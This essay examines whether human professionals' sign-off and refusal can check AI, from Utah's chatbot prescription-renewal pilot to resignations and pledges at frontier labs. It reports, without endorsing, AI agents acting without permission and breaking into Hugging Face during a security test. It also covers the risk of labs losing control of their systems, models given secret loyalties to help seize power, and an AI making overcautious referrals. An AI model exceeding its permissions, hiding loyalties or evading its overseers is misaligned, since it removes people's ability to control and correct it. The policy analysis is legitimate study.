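In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The state promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company kept to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The contract covered 192 drugs and excluded controlled substances. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

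The trial has three phases, as set out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026):

1. A doctor approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards.
3. The AI sends renewals, and doctors check a random sample.

In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although people often describe the system as AI prescribing without a doctor. The company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

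In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). It referred the rest to a doctor, who thought 31% of these referrals were overcautious. At these rates, the AI and the doctor would both have renewed about 655 of every 1,000 requests. The AI would have renewed another 65 for which the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A doctor's approval now catches those 65, most of which random checks would miss.

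The disagreements between Doctronic's AI and the doctors reviewing it may not matter much. After about three months, Utah had heard of no serious safety incidents, and the disagreements reported to it carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Officials also told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* pointed out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. For a newer trial, in which an AI treats acne, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before it relaxes the doctors' review, a threshold that Doctronic's 91% would not meet.

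### What the medical board's objection changed

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026)).

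The state refused the next day. Officials replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and reminded the members that their board was only advisory. They also complained that the members had written the letter outside a public meeting. The board later ratified the letter unanimously at a public meeting.

The objection still seems to have changed the trial. The board now has a working group that sees proposals before the state approves them. Officials have also tightened the rules on health records and removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. They now require 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before the company can move to phase two, instead of the original 250 in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outside experts had criticised the trial too, so the board cannot take credit for all of these changes.

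The AI renewals didn't require any action from the board, so it had nothing to withhold. They do still require a pharmacist to dispense the drug. Under the agreements, a pharmacist may refer any AI renewal to one of the company's doctors. If Utah's pharmacists agreed to refer every renewal, they could restore the doctor's review that the later phases remove. But some patients would get their drugs late, and pharmacy chains might discipline staff who routinely referred renewals.

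By October, the state had expanded the programme to include trials by Legion Health, August AI and the acne company Nolla Health, and two large hospital groups had joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Officials had also asked the medical board to help them assess about 40 further proposals.

### Removing the signer for good

Utah's waivers are temporary, but other proposals would change the law permanently. The federal Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state concerned authorised it and the FDA approved or cleared it. The bill appears to have made no progress since. ABC News reported that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Other states, by contrast, are passing laws to ensure that only humans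 hold licences, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

Courts control who may practise law, so trials of legal services usually need a court's permission. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has let approved companies offer legal help through software or people without a law licence. Arizona lets people who are not lawyers own law firms but requires each of these firms to employ a compliance lawyer. Utah has never required one, as members of the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform noted in its *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026). England's solicitors' regulator was more cautious when it authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to pursue small unpaid debts, in 2025. Named solicitors remain answerable for everything the system produces.

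The main argument for these changes is that many people now get no professional help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Patients who cannot get an appointment may run out of a drug they have taken safely for years, and their only alternative to an AI renewal may be no renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also compares AI renewal with renewal by busy doctors, who do not always have a patient's full record in front of them.

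This argument is strong for cheap, repetitive work in which mistakes are easy to fix. In Utah it is still mostly a prediction. After three months the state had no solid evidence of benefit, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. Removing the signer also removes someone to hold responsible. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but that courts have not decided whether an AI company would be (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

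Utah has dealt with this by keeping a doctor's name on every renewal. In the later phases, that doctor can approve renewals through a general protocol without seeing each one first, so the signature no longer shows that a doctor looked at the patient's case before the drug went out.

### Signing without reading

Professionals were approving work they had barely looked at long before AI could draft it. In 2014, a federal judge in New Jersey ruled that the law firm Pressler & Pressler had misled a debtor by filing a collection lawsuit that implied a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. The lawyer who approved the lawsuit had spent about four seconds on it and went through 673 that day. An appeals court later set the ruling aside so that the judge could reconsider whether the debtor was entitled to sue the firm.

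ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna said that the process sped up payment and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. A law like California's, which lets only a doctor refuse a claim, may therefore change little if one doctor can refuse thousands in a day.

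An engineer's seal or signature doesn't prove that the engineer did the work. In the US Virgin Islands, an engineer admitted letting someone else put his seal on land surveys he had no part in. The man who prepared the surveys told the licensing board that "everyone does it", according to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*. In Florida, a man forged his engineer father's signature hundreds of times. The state's engineering board could seek $3.6 million in fines but had little power to collect them (ENR's *Florida Board*).

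Even careful readers tend to defer to a machine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. A signer who saw the AI's answer only after reaching their own would probably do better, but would take longer.

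### How many willing signers a deployment needs

Hasty approval also weakens collective refusal, because a company needs fewer willing signers if each one works faster. Suppose that an AI service handles 100,000 prescription renewals a day and its doctors work eight hours:

| How the doctors review | Doctors needed |
|---|---|
| Two minutes on every renewal | 417 |
| 12 seconds on every renewal | 42 |
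| Two minutes on a 10% sample | 42 |
| 1.2 seconds on every renewal, as at Cigna | 5 |

The United States has about a million doctors. If 99.9% of them joined a boycott, 1,000 would still be left, more than enough for even the slowest review, although each would need a licence in the patient's state. Doctors who refuse to sign are therefore unlikely to stop a service like this unless they are nearly unanimous or the work needs a rare specialist. The same is true of lawyers who refuse to sign ordinary court filings. Refusal is more likely to work on large engineering projects, where responsible charge ties each signer to one design for months and few people may be qualified.

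Professionals could instead refuse to sign faster than they can read. A limit on approvals per day would let patients keep the service while making the company pay for real review. It would be easier to check than how carefully a signer reads, because the software records the time of each approval. Doctors or lawyers in independent practice who agreed on a limit among themselves might break competition law, so they would be safer asking their licensing board to set one.

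## Whether refusal could check frontier AI

Daily limits on approvals could slow AI in pharmacies and courts, but a frontier lab doesn't need anyone's signature to train a model. Most licensed professionals encounter a model only after a lab has built and released it. Reis argues that pressure from researchers and engineers inside the labs should supplement regulation. How much pressure they could apply depends on which steps a lab cannot take without them.

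### Who is necessary at each stage

| Stage | Whom the lab or user needs | Licensed? | Who could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A few researchers and engineers who can manage a very large run | No | Staff from rival labs and, increasingly, AI |
| Use inside the lab | Staff who run and monitor the systems | No | Colleagues or AI agents |
| Public release | People who test the model and write its safety report | No | Other employees or contractors |
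| Use in licensed work | The doctor, lawyer or engineer who signs | Yes | Another licence holder, or nobody if the state waives the rule |
| Military use | Staff cleared to work on classified networks | No, but they need security clearance | Other cleared staff, or another lab |

No American law requires anyone in particular to approve a training run, so refusal could stop one only if the people refusing were hard to replace. Many programmers can help with a run, but few have planned one that keeps tens of thousands of chips working on a single model for weeks. Most of the people who could replace those few already work for competitors.

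Licensed engineers help build the data centres that labs need to train bigger models. American building departments generally require an engineer's seal on the structural and electrical drawings for a large building. But the engineers' rules concern the safety of the building, and thousands of engineers could seal the drawings if others refused. The lab also no longer needs the engineers once the data centre is running.

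People outside a lab cannot refuse to cooperate with a model they have not heard of, and a lab can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in such use, but nobody has to approve the use itself. Serious harm can happen at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic that August, warns that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing" (Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

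David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI was a small test of whether refusal could check public release. Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model but does not specify who must write it. Robinson's resignation became public in early October. By 17 November OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models.

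Licensed professionals have a much stronger legal basis for refusing, but it covers only particular uses of AI. Even if every doctor refused to sign AI prescriptions, a lab could still sell the same model to programmers. For military uses, the Pentagon can turn to several suppliers.

### How OpenAI's staff reversed a decision in 2023

The employees of one frontier lab have forced a decision on its directors. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly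 new board.

The signatories risked very little. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire anyone who left. It also had rights to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the signatories could have continued much the same work there. If they had left, the directors would have kept a company with almost no staff. The directors could also meet the demand quickly, since it required no change to any product or contract.

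Many of the employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put that deal in doubt. Microsoft and other investors wanted him back too, so the letter was not the only pressure on the board. But investors had no power to remove the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI, and the threat of a mass departure probably did more than anything else to persuade it.

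The staff used their leverage to undo a restraint on the company. OpenAI had given control to a non-profit board partly so that people without a financial stake could overrule its executives. The board's most serious attempt to do so, dismissing the chief executive, failed within five days. The directors may have used their power badly. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Even so, later directors know that the staff may side with the chief executive against them.

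A refusal to build a dangerous model would have few of these advantages. Investors would oppose it, and the refusers' own shares could lose value. Competitors might hire them, but only to do the same kind of work they had refused.

### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest phase of training a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon considered their safety work inadequate under the pressure of the race, not fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone to take such a risk.

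Labs pay partly in shares that employees keep only if they stay long enough, so people who refuse can lose far more than their salary. Coxon, for example, left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*).

His posts drew 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as the announcement by Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes this attention to timing. People had been making similar warnings for years, but by September the public had also heard about the Hugging Face break-in and AI solving a famous problem in mathematics.

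Coxon's former colleagues also backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had resigned with such warnings before, but this time important people who were staying agreed in public.

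Robinson published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

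Five days later Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he accepted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to the labs' information and resources. But he thought the labs' safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes gave way to preparing the next model for release. He also offered an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that stays under human control. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

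That offer resembles Microsoft's in 2023, but OpenAI's staff would have continued their frontier work if they had moved to Microsoft. A researcher who joins LawZero stops contributing to the race, at least for a while. However, LawZero can hire only a small part of the labs' workforce, and staff who hold valuable shares would probably have to give up a lot of money to join.

### Whether the departures changed what the labs did

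So far the departures seem to have affected what the labs' leaders say more than what the labs do. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. Amodei and Altman also gave speeches to the United Nations Security Council that Bengio found very similar to his own.

The best candidate for a change in conduct is OpenAI, which scrapped a model called Astra 6.1 in September and was pausing training by early October. Both decisions came after Coxon's posts, but OpenAI was also dealing with a series of disclosures about agents that had acted without permission, which would have been reason enough. Doubts inside the company also predated the publicity. Hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether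 things were moving too fast (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)). Whatever the reason for the pause, OpenAI was selling a new flagship within about six weeks.

Coxon, Benton and Robinson left separately, for different reasons, and set no conditions for returning, so their departures were not a collective refusal. A lab can replace three people without negotiating.

### The case for staying

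Many safety researchers at the labs feel trapped, according to Benton. They think less conscientious people will take over if their companies stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm by continuing.

In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defended staying at careful AI companies. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that careful companies should stop even if their competitors continue, and that their worried employees should quit. He would prefer every country to agree on a pause, but he thinks such an agreement will probably fail and that the outcome will then depend on which companies are ahead. A careful company with a lead could spend the extra months making its most advanced model safe before releasing it, but it may lose that lead if careful people leave.

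Decker (2026) adds an economic reason in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Safety measures take money and time, which only a company that is ahead can spare. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker's post carried an advertisement from Mechanize, an AI company, though he says this did not affect his views.

The programmer Vitalik Buterin objects that nearly every company in a race believes it is the good one. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that Alexander's careful plan is in practice the same as a nationalist one, which is to get ahead quickly so that worse people do not. He proposes to judge a strategy by what would happen if everyone followed it, and if every lab followed Alexander's, none would slow down. Alexander replied that he had always put bargaining first, with a pause among the most safety-minded companies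 as his second choice (Pace, in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, 2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail. But he doubts that a few more resignations would hurt the careful labs' chances, because resignations also warn the public and make other kinds of restraint easier. This seems right for small numbers, but Alexander's worry would be much more serious if a third of one lab's safety staff left.

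The argument also depends on which job a person would leave. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) expects that if someone declines a safety job at a lab, the lab will hire someone equally talented who cares less about extinction. That person would work on releasing the current model, and the lab would not slow down. A commenter replied that labs sometimes leave such jobs unfilled or hire weaker candidates. If so, each refusal deprives the lab of safety work.

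Halberstadt admits that the same reasoning might justify taking a job that makes models more powerful, and has no clear answer to this. In practice, though, a lab that loses pretraining researchers may slow down, while one that loses safety researchers may keep its pace and take more risks. Bengio addresses his appeal to people who put safety first, and many of them presumably work on safety. A refusal meant to slow a lab should start with people like Coxon, and safety staff should have a clearer idea of what leaving would achieve.

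### How AI weakens the staff's leverage

Belfield credited the AI community's past successes to scarce talent and a coherent shared culture. The argument over leaving shows that people who agree about the danger no longer agree on what to do about it. AI is also now making talent less scarce.

In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI companies' systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

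Google DeepMind reported different results in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company said its progress had not sped up significantly (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The two findings concern different companies and measure different things, so both may be true.

The 88% is less reassuring for staff than it sounds because it counts code changes rather than people. Suppose an engineer who used to write ten changes a week can now steer fifty. The company still needs a human for most of its changes, but it could make the same number with about a fifth of the engineers.

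The earlier delay model can show the effect with hypothetical figures, which are not estimates for any lab. In the second row, AI does half of what the staff used to do. In the third, replacements also arrive twice as fast because AI makes the work easier to learn.

| Case | People (N) | Share needed (m) | Share refusing (r) | Replacements a month (h) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 10 | 5 months |
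| AI does half the work | 100 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 10 | 1 month |
| Replacements also arrive twice as fast | 100 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 20 | 2 weeks |

Automation also raises the number of people who must refuse before the project stalls. In the first row, it stalls once more than 20 of the 100 refuse. In the second and third, more than 60 must refuse, so an organiser would need a clear majority rather than a minority.

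Small teams of specialists are an exception. In the earlier example, two refusals in a team of five delayed the project by four months, and an AI that could do everything except the team's work would not shorten that delay. The delay may put the project further behind than it used to, because a rival whose research has doubled in speed gets twice as far in the same time. Five people can also reach an agreement more easily than a hundred. But management will know who they are, and can pay them to stay or train substitutes in advance. They also keep their leverage only until AI can do their work too.

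### Replacing people removes a restraint on power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply the same reasoning to governments. People who seize or abuse power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, for instance, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues warn that sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one leader could replace soldiers and officials, so that the leader would need very few human supporters.

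They see a similar danger inside AI projects. Someone senior could give models a secret loyalty, or keep the most capable ones for a small group. Today such a person would need help from engineers, some of whom might object or tell somebody. If AI did the engineering, fewer people would be in a position to object.

This argument applies to systems that can take over nearly all of the work, which DeepMind's figures suggest its models could not do in October 2026. Needing employees' cooperation also does not always restrain a company, since OpenAI's staff used their leverage to protect a chief executive. The argument still implies that a company or government that wants employees to remain a check should decide which jobs to keep for people before AI can do them. Davidson and colleagues also propose training models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, and having outsiders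 audit them for hidden loyalties. Part of the power to refuse would then be built into the models and would depend on who controls their training.

### Requiring a licensed person's approval

A law could require a licensed engineer to approve each large training run or release. Nuclear power may be a better model for this than the engineer's seal. Robinson has called for the labs to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may operate a reactor's controls. Each licence covers a particular plant, so the owner cannot quickly bring in operators from elsewhere.

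Such a law would have to define which runs and releases it covers, and end the exemption for in-house engineers. It would also need technical standards for when to withhold approval. Without them, a signer who refused would be in much the same position as Grace Pierce, with only a personal judgement to set against the employer's. A signer would also find it hard to meet the usual rule that an engineer must control the work from conception to completion when hundreds of people and many AI agents build a model together.

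A lab could avoid the rule by splitting a run into smaller ones, by improving an old model instead of training a new one, or, if the rule covered only releases, by keeping the model for its own use. It could also look for a compliant signer. In aviation, which has had this problem, American regulators let some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. A congressional investigation after the two 737 MAX crashes found that many of these employees had felt undue pressure from the company, and in 2020 Congress made it illegal to interfere with their work. An AI law would need to protect signers in the same way, and preferably require that the lab not pay them.

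If only one state had such a law, labs could train in another state's data centres. A national rule could push training abroad. Requiring approval to sell a model in the United States would cover foreign companies that want American customers, but it would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without approval once the files are online.

### A contractual right to refuse

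The right to decline particular projects, which DeepMind's union organisers want, needs only the employer's agreement. But when an employee declines, the employer could still give the work to a colleague or an AI agent. It could also describe the work as general research, which nobody can separate from the use the employee objects to.

The displacement in this case happens inside the company, so the clause would need to address it there. It could require management to tell the board how many people had declined a project and why. It could also stop the project for an outside review once, say, a fifth of the team had declined. Individual refusals would then work more like a collective refusal, without anyone having to organise one. This trigger would become less effective as AI shrank the team, and if the company did stop, another lab could still do the work.

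Halberstadt suggests that people publish their limits before they join, so that friends can hold them to account. This doesn't require the employer's consent and places little burden on an applicant. It also gives colleagues some idea of who might act with them.

### Conditional pledges across labs

A pledge that binds staff at several labs would answer the objection that a rival will carry on. It needs a trigger everyone can recognise, such as a lab starting a training run above a stated size. It also needs more signatures as AI takes over more of the work. In the automated project above, a pledge that took effect once 30 of the 100 staff had signed would put the signers' jobs at risk without delaying the project.

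Pledges between the companies themselves face other obstacles. Benton notes that labs which agreed to hold back together could be liable under competition law, so they would need legal protection from the government. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) also doubts that a conditional promise is easier to obtain than a pause. A company that has made such a promise must act on ambiguous signs of what its rivals are doing, which companies seldom do.

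Irving prefers a limited pause, in which one lab would stop its most advanced training on its own terms, move the staff to safety work and products, and start again if nobody followed. Employees could adapt the idea by refusing to work on capabilities for three months and returning if no other lab's staff had joined them. This would limit both what they lose and how far a rival could get ahead. In the United States they would still need legal advice, because the law usually doesn't protect employees who refuse only part of their job.

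A lab could evade a pledge by renaming the work or by using AI to do what professionals refuse to do. Labs outside the agreement are a bigger problem. If the closest one is six months behind, a longer pause would give it the lead, unless its progress depends on copying the leading labs. Some of it probably does, since developers can train models on the outputs of better ones, so a pause by the leading labs might slow the others too. Open-weight models released before the pause would remain available to everyone.

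### Protecting people who disclose

Disclosure requires less of staff than refusal does, because one person with good evidence can be enough, without majority support. A law protecting disclosure would have to cover everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, whereas SB 53 covers only employees with certain safety duties. The law would also have to cover reports of dangers that break no existing rule.

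Companies can weaken such protection by limiting who knows about a project, or by dismissing people on other grounds. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The public cannot tell whether the dismissals were ordinary enforcement or a warning to others, and Bot Mutiny found no reported connection with Robinson's departure. Automation makes the problem worse because there are fewer potential witnesses when AI agents do engineers' work.

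Outside evaluators can make up for some of the lost witnesses. Benton decided to join METR partly because he doubts that politicians will restrain the labs while nobody outside can see what they are doing. But evaluators depend on the company for access, as Anthropic's redactions show. A law could give evaluators a right to that access.

Protected disclosure causes less displacement than the other proposals because it takes no labour away from the lab, so a competitor gains nothing directly. But if a disclosure led a government to stop the lab, rivals elsewhere could continue. An American law would not protect an engineer in China who reported a danger at a Chinese company to the authorities there. Outsiders can discover some dangers of an open-weight model more easily because anyone can test it after its release, but by then its developer can no longer withdraw it.
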